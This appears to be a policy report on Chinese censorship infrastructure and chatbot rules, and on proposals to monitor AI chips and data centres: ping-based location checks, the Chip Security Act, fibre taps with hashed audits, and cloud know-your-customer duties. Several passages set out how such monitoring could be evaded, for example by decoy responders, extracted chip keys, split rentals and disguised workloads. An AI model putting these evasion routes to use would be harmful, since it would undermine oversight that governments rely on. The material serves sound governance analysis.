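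By then, the system had spread well beyond the state operator. Six companies took part in 2022 and at least 13 by 2024, with equipment in 26 data centres in seven towns and cities. The National Cyber Security Center controls the system from two command centres, in Yangon and the capital, Naypyidaw. Geedge gave the government a list of 55 applications to block first, including the encrypted messaging app Signal.

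Justice For Myanmar says the system affects 33.4 million people. This appears to be the number of internet users in Myanmar, so it measures the system's reach rather than how many people officials have watched. The group also links telecoms data to arrests and executions, but in its most specific example, the Norwegian operator Telenor handed over the data after the coup and before the Geedge system was running.

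Frontiir denied having Geedge hardware on its premises, while the owner of the mobile operator ATOM would neither confirm nor deny that such a system existed. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar* treats the claims about all 13 companies as allegations and notes which companies did not respond. The documents support Justice For Myanmar's account, since they include a diagram of the equipment in Frontiir's data centre and a record of Frontiir reporting gaps in the collection of traffic logs.

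InterSecLab, a research group that spent nine months studying the files, found that Geedge also had contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and a fifth country, which the group could not identify. According to Wu, the company also serves governments inside China, in places such as Xinjiang, Jiangsu and Fujian. This lends some support to the network engineers who say provincial filtering extends beyond Henan.

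Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) explains that Pakistan had been using equipment from Sandvine, a Canadian company that ended its contract under pressure from US sanctions. Geedge took over in 2023 and built on Sandvine's hardware, adding better tools for tracking local traffic and blocking VPNs. The sanctions removed Sandvine but left a working access point for its more capable replacement.

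### Why companies censor themselves

Geedge's equipment is designed to control networks, so it is poorly suited to dealing with a single post on a Chinese social network. The connection between the user and the platform is usually encrypted, and blocking the whole platform over one post would be excessive. The platform itself can read the post and delete it. Similarly, a message between two people in China on the chat app WeChat may never reach the border filter, but it passes through the servers of WeChat's owner.

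Chinese law makes platforms responsible for illegal content. Batke and Edelson explain in *Service-Level Censorship* that the authorities can hold a company liable whether or not it knew the content was illegal. Many of the prohibited categories are vague, and officials can't publish a full list of forbidden subjects, such as the 1989 massacre around Tiananmen Square, without drawing attention to them. Other subjects become sensitive without notice. In mid-2023, cremation figures began to vanish from websites because they revealed a jump in deaths after the government ended its COVID restrictions.

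The authorities sometimes send instructions about particular cases. In August 2023, they told platforms to remove songs, videos and merchandise connected with a band called Slap. But each company usually has to write its own list of banned words. Researchers have repeatedly found that these lists differ between companies, which would be unlikely if the government supplied them.

Batke and Edelson think this arrangement suits the government. An official list would give companies an excuse to leave up anything it didn't mention. A company that has to guess where the limit is will tend to delete too much. The same incentive may have produced the huge blocklist in Henan, but here the people guessing work for private companies.

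Software screens posts first, removing some for a single word and others for a combination of words. One censor explained that "concentration camp" is acceptable unless it appears with "Xinjiang". Users have long replaced banned words with others that sound the same, and in 2015 this kept posts online about three times longer. By 2021, the search company Baidu and WeChat's owner, Tencent, were checking for such substitutions. WeChat also scans images, and livestreaming sites scan sound and video.

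Human censors review what the software can't settle. ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese version, Douyin, had more than 3,000 censors in one city in 2019. Companies posted over 1.7 million job advertisements for this work between 2015 and 2022. A censor at a large search engine said that front-line staff check more than 10,000 items a day, which is about one every three seconds in an eight-hour shift. Nobody can weigh a difficult case in three seconds, so much of this review must be quick confirmation of what the software has flagged.

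The political scientist Blake Miller found that Chinese platforms disobeyed censorship instructions when obeying would hurt business, based on censored posts and internal chat logs from the social network Weibo. Censorship costs money, and a platform that deletes every lively argument will lose users to its competitors. Platforms can also make censorship less annoying to users. Weibo has sometimes hidden a post from everyone except its author, who may not notice that it was censored.

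The government knows it can't fully trust the companies, so it checks on them. In 2020, the Cyberspace Administration of China hired the institute that houses the MESA Lab to build an automated system that posts forbidden material on commercial platforms and measures how they respond. This is a sensible way to supervise a company that reports on itself, and it would work for some AI rules too. For example, a regulator could test a chatbot by sending it forbidden requests, without access to the chips that run it.

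Platforms also report users to the authorities, much as some AI proposals would have cloud companies report customers. A 2021 study by Gallagher and Miller found that a user's influence affected reporting more than the subject of the post did. A company was more likely to report someone with many followers, or whose post was spreading quickly, than an unknown person who wrote something worse. These reports help the government identify people who might be able to organise others, as well as people who have broken a rule.

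### Chatbots and the companies that offer them

Chatbots pose a new problem for this system because the company's own software writes the forbidden text. China's main response is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued in July 2023, effective that August. The measures make the provider of a public AI service responsible for the content as its producer, a heavier responsibility than hosting someone else's post. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

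Before launching a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration. In practice, this covers general chatbots. The company can carry out the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it.

A technical document from February 2024 sets out the assessment. The company must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination and commercial wrongdoing. It must ask the model at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords.

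In two further tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable questions, which includes some about China's political system, history and culture. A chatbot that avoids every question about politics would therefore fail. This is unusual in Chinese censorship, where platforms rarely get into trouble with the government for deleting too much.

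Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content with hidden information in the file and, in many cases, a visible notice. A national standard based on the 2024 document took effect in November 2025. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law followed in January 2026. They include a general commitment to monitor the risks of AI but would change little in a chatbot company's daily work.

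Batke and Edelson describe how companies meet these demands. During training, developers can leave out unwanted material and teach the model to give approved answers. Once the chatbot is in use, a separate filter checks the user's questions and the model's answers for sensitive words and can end the conversation. The software company Qihoo 360 combines such a filter with human reviewers, who read chats and update the list of words. Users of some chatbots can see the filtering happen. A version of DeepSeek's chatbot sometimes began to answer a question, then deleted the answer seconds later and suggested another subject.

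A Chinese model running on a server abroad usually gives less censored answers than the same model in China, because the live filter is part of the Chinese service, not the model. Any censorship the developers trained into the model remains when it is copied, so someone who downloads it and runs it on their own computer avoids the filter but may still get the approved account of Tiananmen.

The border filter plays only a supporting role. If a foreign AI service doesn't comply with Chinese law, the Interim Measures allow the Cyberspace Administration to have other agencies block it. This protects the registration system, since a provider in California has no Chinese licence that regulators could revoke. But the filter can't be used to check an answer that a chatbot in Beijing gives to a user in Shanghai. If the chatbot were abroad, its traffic would cross the border but would normally be encrypted.

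The Interim Measures apply only to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a very capable model and use it internally for months without registering it under these rules.

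## The case for monitoring AI chips and data centres

A country that regulates only public AI services leaves the same gap as China's chatbot rules. People who want to monitor hardware point out that even a secret model has to run on physical chips. A government that could find the chips and check what they were running wouldn't have to wait for a company to launch a product.

Advocates want AI chips and data centres monitored for two purposes. One is to enforce American export controls, which mainly requires knowing where chips are. The other is to let rival governments agree on limits to AI, which requires knowing what the chips are computing. Location is much easier to check, and Congress is close to making location checks compulsory.

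### Enforcing export controls

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, argues that these controls are only as effective as their enforcement, which depends on being able to check whether buyers comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, is responsible for enforcement. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says the bureau has "no reliable way" to know where chips go after the initial export. The bureau also has very little money and staff for the task, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

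The chip supply chain makes enforcement harder. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote a study of chip tracking for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. He explains that American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories in other countries make them. A chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is a chance to divert it. By one estimate, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

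Relying on the sellers has worked badly. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes what happened with Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider in November 2023, although it had no customers, no experience of running data centres and hardly any money. Megaspeed then bought billions of dollars' worth of chips, some of which allegedly ended up in China. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that he did not know at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

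Investigators have yet to establish what Nvidia knew. Even if the company acted in good faith, its list didn't stop the chips, because Nvidia wasn't the seller. A check on the chip itself would still work after several resales and wouldn't depend on how carefully each seller vetted its customers.

### Agreements between rivals

The other, more ambitious purpose is to verify limits on AI that the United States and China might agree on. Cankaya lists some possible limits in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Governments could require developers to report AI systems during and after training, and to get approval before using them, even internally. They could also ban uses such as covert influence campaigns and require models to reason in text that people can read. Cankaya expects the rules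 the two countries negotiate to depend largely on which ones they can verify.

The strongest argument for monitoring hardware is probably that it would expose governments that cheat and help honest ones prove they have stopped a dangerous project. Without verification, honest governments have no easy way to prove this, and a government that suspects its rival of cheating has a reason to cheat too. Reports from companies can't provide this verification, because a company may be helping its own government to cheat. Cankaya plans for that case by treating each government and all its domestic companies as a single conspiracy.

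For an agreement of this kind, Cankaya wants a record of every individual workload, which is far more than any export rule would need. Knowing where the chips are is not enough. Cankaya thinks it is also not enough to know the total amount of computing that went into a model, or how a data centre divides its time between training and inference, because those totals wouldn't show whether a company had used an approved model for a banned purpose.

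### How a chip can show where it is

Location verification means any method of checking where an AI chip physically is after its sale. In the version that advocates discuss most, a trusted server sends a short message, or ping, to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. A signal can travel only so fast, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

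The division by two is there because the signal has to go to the chip and come back.

Suppose a company buys chips for a data centre in Singapore, and a trusted server in the city pings them. Signals in optical fibre travel 200 kilometres per millisecond. If someone has moved the chips to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the signal needs at least 13 milliseconds each way, so a reply takes at least 26 milliseconds. If a reply arrives after 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within 200 kilometres of the server, an area that includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia but no part of China.

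A fast reply proves that the chip is close, but a slow reply can also come from a nearby chip, because cables rarely run straight and busy routers add delay. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest result, but even if every reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip may be in a badly connected building in Singapore. An inspector then has a reason to ask questions but no proof of smuggling. Servers in several cities can narrow down the location, since the chip has to be within range of all of them.

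Timing a chip's reply is useful because a smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends the method for this reason. GPS is much more precise but easier to fake. Enforcing export controls mostly requires knowing which country a chip is in, and timing is usually precise enough for that.

A smuggler might instead leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer pings in place of the missing chip. China's forged DNS answers succeed in a similar way, because nothing in them shows who wrote them. Chip designers can prevent this impersonation with a digital signature. The server puts a new random number in every ping, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware. A decoy without the key can only forward the ping to Shenzhen and wait for the signed reply, which takes at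 least 26 milliseconds.

A radio link could shorten the delay a little, because radio waves travel through air at about 300 kilometres per millisecond. The reply from Shenzhen would still take more than 17 milliseconds, which is far too slow to pass for a chip in Singapore. The more serious danger is that someone could extract the key from the chip and put it in a decoy, which could then answer from Singapore indefinitely.

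### What CSET found

CSET's researchers compared pings with the alternatives in a 2026 study. They considered physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software, and automatic geolocation. Automatic geolocation includes GPS, pings, and methods that infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to.

CSET judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings currently meet all four criteria. Every other method falls short on security, and some are also inaccurate or hard to verify. CSET recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security initially let companies use any method that meets the criteria.

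The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each method would detect per dollar. Pings detected at least as many as physical inspections in every scenario. This is plausible, because a server can ping one more chip for almost nothing, while an inspector has to travel to every site. The result is unlikely to depend on one assumption about prices, since it holds across so many scenarios. But all the scenarios come from the same model, so they would share any mistake in how it represents smugglers' behaviour.

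Feldgoise told Tavenner that pings still have "serious limitations", and that inspectors would be useful for following up suspicious results. Drawing on another outlet's account of CSET's work, Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that pings can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, so they can't reliably distinguish between neighbouring data centres. It adds that pings can't show who is using the chip, and that adversaries with enough resources might be able to fake a chip's location.

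The 20-mile limit matters little for export controls, since Singapore and Shenzhen are much farther apart than that. It matters much more that pings can't identify who is using the chips. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and every ping will correctly show that the chips are in Malaysia. Pings might have exposed any Megaspeed chips that went to China, but not those that stayed in Southeast Asia under the control of a Chinese company.

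According to CSET, pings would give investigators leads by flagging chips that are not where they should be, and would force smugglers to spend money on evasion. The added expense might deter some smuggling, but Feldgoise says nobody can know how much.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make some form of location verification compulsory for American chips sold abroad. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Cotton's version covered high-performance chips in export-control categories 3A090 and 4A090. Before shipping these chips, exporters would have had to fit them with "chip security mechanisms", which could include export certificates, software authentication or regular check-ins with a server. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

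The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. The Commerce Department would have one year after the Act became law to require a security mechanism on covered chips when they are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether a chip had been illegally diverted, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques already feasible when the Act became law. This probably rules out mechanisms that need a new kind of chip.

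The committee defines a mechanism broadly. The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and specifically includes periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* praises the bill for letting companies choose among these, while Rehman says that the Commerce Department would decide. The difference matters because CSET found inventory software insufficiently secure. A company free to pick the cheapest option might comply with the Act using a method that a competent smuggler could defeat.

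Rehman objects to the word "periodic" because a buyer who knows when the auditors are coming can move the chips, or bring them back, before they arrive. Nuclear inspectors avoid this problem by arriving at random or at very short notice. Rehman also thinks a year is too long to wait, given how quickly AI is developing. Rehman is not a lawyer and calls the analysis shallow, but the point about notice is good. The department could fix the problem by requiring surprise visits, which nothing in the quoted text seems to prevent.

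The best-known objection to the bill is that it would put a backdoor or an off switch into American chips. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes a clause under which nobody may interpret the Act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The clause would stop officials from using this Act to demand a kill switch, but it wouldn't stop a company from adding one voluntarily or Congress from requiring one in another law. It is therefore weaker than the fund's claim that the bill forbids these mechanisms.

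The Act is close to passing. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported on a move to add the Act and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). His was the last approval the measures needed to join the bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). On 5 December, McGuire wrote that Congress would probably pass all three by the end of the year.

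Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure is much more likely to become law if it is included in one. Negotiators can still change or remove it before the final vote. A similar chip bill, the Gain AI Act, was dropped from last year's package after Nvidia lobbied against it.

### Whether chip tracking is feasible

Critics have long argued that tracking chips would not work. In May 2025, Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* called real-time tracking "simply not feasible at scale". Chips sit inside servers, often in complicated facilities that outsiders can't easily inspect, and governments would need vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation to make sense of the data. The article also argues that location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company's customers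 or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

IAPS, by contrast, had found that companies could add ping-based checks to chips using software alone, and estimated that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The two positions are closer than they seem, because a regulator who wants to know once a month which country a chip is in doesn't need real-time tracking, and a few servers in the right cities can cover a large region.

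Nvidia's behaviour suggests that IAPS was right about this. The chip industry opposed the bill, but Nvidia had privately told Bill Foster, one of the bill's backers in the House, that the tracking requirements were technically feasible, according to a November 2026 *MIT Technology Review* report relayed by Newsroom America. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits, and already covers more than 100,000 chips.

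Fleet Intelligence is not yet a strong check. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not announced a start date for the requirement, a list of the chips it covers or a penalty for companies that refuse. The tool relies on attestation, in which a chip sends a signed statement about itself, and Nvidia supports this only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so it may be of little use for older chips already abroad. 100,000 chips is also less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken into China in two years.

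Tracking chips is clearly feasible when the customer cooperates. It is less clear how well it works against customers who try to cheat, and they matter most. The argument about context also still holds, because even perfect tracking of the chip in Singapore would not show anyone outside the data centre what it was computing.

Nvidia's requirement is a private condition of sale, so it is not a monitoring hook. The Chip Security Act could turn it into one by requiring sellers to make their chips verifiable. The hook would be narrow by Chinese standards, because a ping reveals only roughly where a chip is and that it is switched on, which is much less than a Chinese data centre's access log reveals.

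### Tapping the links in a data centre

A monitor has to be inside the data centre to find out what the chips are doing. Cankaya proposes copying the traffic that enters and leaves the servers. The system would use existing parts and attach to data centres that are already running, so governments could install it in weeks or months. Cankaya expects companies and politicians to accept it only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

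In a monitoring agreement, the prover, whose compute is monitored, fears that the other side will steal its models, code and customer data. The verifier, which checks the prover's claims, fears that the prover will secretly run forbidden workloads. Either side may have the best hackers in the world, and neither will trust electronics made by the other. Cankaya proposes letting each side use its own computers and limiting the shared equipment to parts simple enough for both to inspect.

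The most important shared part is the passive splitter, which divides the light in one optical fibre between two or more others. In its simplest form, it is glass strands fused together. It has no software or electronics, so an inspector with a microscope can confirm that it only divides light.

In Myanmar, the Tiangou gateway copies traffic in much the same way, but the government can search the records. In Cankaya's design, the readable data never leaves the prover's building, even in encrypted form.

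Only a stream of commitments leaves. Each commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of a record. The hash reveals nothing useful about the record, but it will no longer match if anyone changes the record later. The verifier can therefore hold the prover to its records without being able to read them.

Cankaya's design taps the front-end network, which carries users' requests, files and results in and out of the servers. It leaves the faster links between the chips alone, because any delay there would slow the whole job. Front-end traffic is also easier to interpret, because a request to a chatbot is readable text, while the chips exchange long lists of numbers. The design also puts devices in the path of the front-end traffic to remove hidden signals, but a small delay there does less harm.

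### How an audit would work

Suppose a user asks a chatbot a question. The request and the answer both travel through a tapped fibre, where a splitter sends a copy of each to the tap, a simple device that nobody can reprogram. The tap takes the packets in groups, mixed with all the other traffic on the line, and calculates a hash of each group without identifying the question.

The tap then sends the hashes to the verifier, but the prover has to be sure the tap isn't sending anything else. Another splitter gives the prover the same stream, and the prover recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to check that they match. A malicious tap might still hide information in the timing of its signals or in slight changes to the light. To prevent this, the prover's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and back, and sends it on with different timing. The verifier receives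 a copy of the result, so it can check that the prover hasn't altered the hashes.

The prover keeps the readable traffic, or a way to reproduce it, and writes a list of what each group of packets contains. It might write, for example, that the hashes from a certain period cover the answer to a certain request. The prover could lie in this list but would risk being caught, because an audit would compare the list with the traffic.

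Later, perhaps much later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover has to load the matching traffic into a sealed set of computers on its own site, some belonging to the prover and some to the verifier. Their only outside connections are controlled links for challenges and results. Each side's machines check the traffic against the hashes, reassemble the question and answer, and run the model again to see whether it gives the recorded answer. Software then checks whether the model was approved and the use was allowed. The computers release a result only if it is the same on both sides' machines. If nothing is wrong, the result may consist only of the hashes that the verifier asked about.

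An audit can fail in several ways. If the prover can't produce the traffic, or the traffic doesn't match its hash, the prover has failed outright. If the model gives a different answer on the second run, the prover may have lied about the workload, or there may be a technical fault. If the two sides' machines produce different outputs, no result leaves the room and an investigation begins. The verifier learns something even from a failed audit, so a dishonest verifier could cause faults on purpose to extract information one bit at a time. The two sides would have to agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate.

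The prover could also unplug the tap, as Mytel's engineers apparently did in Myanmar, but the verifier would notice quickly because the hashes would stop arriving. To hide something while keeping the system running, the prover would need to send the verifier false hashes that passed every later audit.

This design works only if all data entering or leaving the servers passes through the tap. A hidden cable or radio transmitter would let the prover run a workload that bypassed it. Cankaya therefore wants cameras or guards to watch who enters the data centre, and sensors to detect unusual radio signals or sounds. With these measures, the monitored area would start to resemble a nuclear site more than an ordinary data centre. The design also can't detect a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about, so an agreement would still need some way to keep track of chips.

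### Why checking a small sample can deter cheating

Auditing every workload would mean running each one at least twice. Cankaya proposes auditing a random sample instead, arguing that a government that has signed an agreement wants to keep any cheating secret and can't just try again after being caught. Cankaya borrows a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, under which cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain.

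The chance of detection rises quickly with the number of violations. If the verifier audits a random share p of all workloads and the prover runs n forbidden ones, the chance of auditing at least one forbidden workload is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, if the verifier audits 0.1% of workloads, a single forbidden workload has a 99.9% chance of escaping. If the prover runs 3,000, the chance that they all escape is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the verifier has about a 95% chance of catching at least one.

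| Forbidden workloads | Chance of auditing at least one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Deterrence may not require a 95% chance of detection. If a government would lose ten times as much by getting caught as it hoped to gain by cheating, a 10% chance is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, and the chance reaches 10% at 106 forbidden workloads. As long as the prover must keep its old records, the verifier can re-examine them with better software, so a cheater also has to fool audit programs that nobody has written yet.

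Sampling is good at detecting activity that takes many steps. The taps can supply evidence of each pass of data through a model, so a secret training run would leave a huge number of records to sample from. But sampling can easily miss rare, serious misuse. Someone who needed only ten answers from a model to design a weapon would have a 99% chance of escaping the audit.

The calculation also assumes that the auditors recognise every forbidden workload they sample. If they recognised only half, the chance of catching someone who ran 3,000 would fall from 95% to 78%, which is still a serious risk for the cheater. But if a prover could reliably disguise forbidden work as something innocent, a larger sample would hardly help.

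False alarms may be a bigger practical problem. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day. If one audit in a million failed because of a harmless computer error, several unexplained failures would occur every day. Treating each one as a violation would soon destroy the agreement, but ignoring them would let cheaters blame violations on computer errors. Cankaya suggests extensive testing to learn what harmless faults look like, and an agreed procedure for investigating the rest. The draft doesn't specify this procedure, which would probably be among the hardest parts of the agreement to negotiate.

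### Mechanisms on the chip itself

Some advocates would build the controls into the chip. The simplest such mechanism is attestation, which some of Nvidia's chips already support. A more forceful one is licensing, in which a chip slows down or stops when its digital licence expires. A regulator could make a missing chip much less useful by refusing to renew its licence, whereas location verification only reveals the theft. Licensing would also give someone a remote off switch, which is what critics of mandated access fear most.

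The most ambitious design is called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. It would place a second, secure processor next to the AI chip, inside a casing that protects both from tampering. The secure processor would monitor the chip and check its activity against a set of rules. For instance, it might confirm that a training run had stayed below an agreed size, without revealing the data or the model. The design is flexible because the parties could change the rules later without replacing the hardware.

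These ideas are at very different stages of readiness. Companies can already use attestation on recent chips and could add pings through software. Licensing could use security features that some chips already have, but would need much stronger protection against a determined owner. A separate secure processor and casing would require new hardware, and Cankaya notes that AI hardware takes years to go from design to delivery. The Chip Security Act would do little to speed this up because it is limited to techniques that are already feasible.

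Cankaya advises researchers to give very low priority to chips that two rival governments could both trust, because proving that a chip contains nothing harmful is extremely hard. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding a component or altering the layout, and that this is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. A review that Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

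This is a strong objection to relying on chips in a treaty, but a much weaker one in export enforcement. To check whether a chip has left Singapore, an American regulator has to trust only the American company that designed it and the factory that made it. Under a treaty, neither China nor the United States would have reason to trust the other's security processors in its own data centres.

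## The case for monitoring through cloud and model companies

A government that wants to monitor its own companies can put legal duties on the companies that already run the chips, and build on the records they already keep. It doesn't need a chip that two rival governments can both trust.

### Four roles for cloud companies

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) argues that compute providers should help enforce AI rules much as banks help enforce the rules against money laundering. Banks have to identify their customers, keep records and refuse some transactions. Cloud companies would have an easier job in one respect, because they could ignore all but the very few customers who rent enough chips to train a leading model. The paper proposes that providers act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

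As securers, cloud companies would protect AI models and training data from theft. They already guard their buildings, update the software that controls their hardware and keep customers' workloads apart. Heim and colleagues think these measures are enough to stop opportunistic thieves but not hackers working for a government, so they want stricter standards for any data centre that can train a leading model. This role gives regulators no information about customers, so even opponents of monitoring could support it.

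Providers would keep basic records of who rented chips, how many and for how long. Nobody would have to analyse the records unless something went wrong. If an AI system caused serious harm, investigators could use them to find out who had trained it. In many cases a provider would hand over its records only in response to a warrant or similar legal demand, though a regulator might want providers to report very large training runs automatically.

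Verification takes more work, because the provider would have to confirm who the customer was and check that its activity matched what it had declared. For example, a developer might claim to be training several small models, which it wouldn't have to report, when it was training one large one. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for less risky work and continuous monitoring for the riskiest.

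A provider acting as an enforcer would respond to a violation by slowing or stopping the customer's workload. It might also refuse to start a large training run until the developer showed that it had notified the government. Providers can already cut off an account easily, for example when a customer doesn't pay, but they can't yet block a particular model without looking at the customer's code. This role seems less alarming than a licence built into the chip, because the law would only give providers another reason to use a power they already have.

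Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that use their own data centres, such as Meta. This closes a loophole but weakens the comparison with banks, because the checker and the customer would have the same shareholders if, for example, Google's cloud business had to check on Google's AI researchers.

### What a cloud company can already see

Most of this monitoring would need little new equipment. Heim and colleagues interviewed providers and read their privacy policies to work out what data the providers collect and how a customer might falsify it.

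| Data | What it could show | Do providers collect it? | How a customer could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is | Yes | Give false details |
| Number of chips and hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Yes | Very difficult |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the workload is training or inference | Yes | Change the workload, probably making it slower |
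| Activity of the chips in each machine | The same, in more detail | Some do | Change the workload, probably making it slower |
| Code and training data | What the customer is building | No | Not applicable |

The number of chips and hours is probably the most useful entry, because it sets a ceiling on what a customer could have done:

maximum computing = number of chips × seconds of use × operations per second

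Suppose a cloud provider rents a customer 20,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications) a second. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds, so the chips could do at most about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set its main reporting threshold at 10²⁶, which this customer could only just have crossed. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, and at 40% of full speed the total would be about 4 × 10²⁵, below the threshold. The provider would have a reason to ask this customer questions, but it could rule out a customer with half as many chips without asking, because those chips could not reach the threshold even at full speed.

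The ceiling is less useful if the customer divides the work among providers. If two providers each rented out 10,000 chips for the same 60 days, each would supply about half the threshold amount of compute and neither would report anything. Criminals similarly split large payments to stay below a bank's reporting limit. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to report in a standard form, so that someone can add up the totals.

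To find out what its chips were doing, a provider would have to look at power use and traffic. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips steadily busy and exchanges little data with the outside world. In one set of tests, software distinguished AI workloads of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. But researchers mostly ran the workloads in such tests themselves, in more controlled conditions than those of a commercial data centre. Heim and colleagues also warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer.

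### Know-your-customer checks

Pings can't identify who is using a chip, but the company that rents it out is well placed to find out. Know-your-customer rules, which come from banking, would require the company to check.

Before renting out enough chips to train a leading model, the provider would verify the customer's legal name, identity documents, payment method and who ultimately owns or controls it. Ownership matters most for export controls, because a Chinese buyer could set up a company in another country to rent the chips. Heim and colleagues point out that banks sometimes commission intelligence reports on the owners of high-risk customers. Cloud companies could afford to do the same, since they would have few customers of this size.

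Nvidia's certification of Megaspeed shows how such checks can fail. A company that expects to earn billions from a customer has little reason to look closely at that customer. A know-your-customer law would need serious penalties, or inspectors who repeat some of the checks.

The United States has come close to requiring its cloud companies to monitor foreign customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make the companies identify these customers and report any that trained a highly capable model. The proposal rested on executive orders that Trump signed in January 2021 and Biden signed in 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The 2021 order could still support the identity checks, but the department appears never to have made them binding. Export controls and sanctions still give cloud companies some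 reason to know who their customers are.

Even the 2024 proposal covered only foreign customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend it to American customers that used enough compute to train a leading model, since a domestic company could just as easily build a dangerous system.

### Logging every workload

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) would ask much more of AI developers. Their November proposal would have each company log every workload it runs, so that outsiders could verify a slowdown in which companies keep their chips but use fewer of them to make AI more capable. In their example, research on capabilities takes 66% of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20% with one.

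The log would measure workloads in GPU-hours, each equal to one AI chip working for an hour. A sample entry for one employee's research records 96,000 GPU-hours, which is what 1,000 chips would use in four days. The entry includes the type of chip, the training program and the dataset. Research entries would also identify any AI agent that started the job and any agents or jobs it started in turn.

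When a customer uses a model, the company would log the customer's account key, the model, the amount of text and whether the conversation is later used for training. It would also keep the transcript, unless it has agreed to retain none of the customer's data.

The company would then convert its different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, and sort its workloads by whether they improve capabilities. Software would do some of the sorting and people would do the rest. Dean and Larsen admit that some workloads are hard to classify, because some safety research also makes models more capable. They would count such work as capabilities research, which would at least make it harder to pass off capabilities research as safety research.

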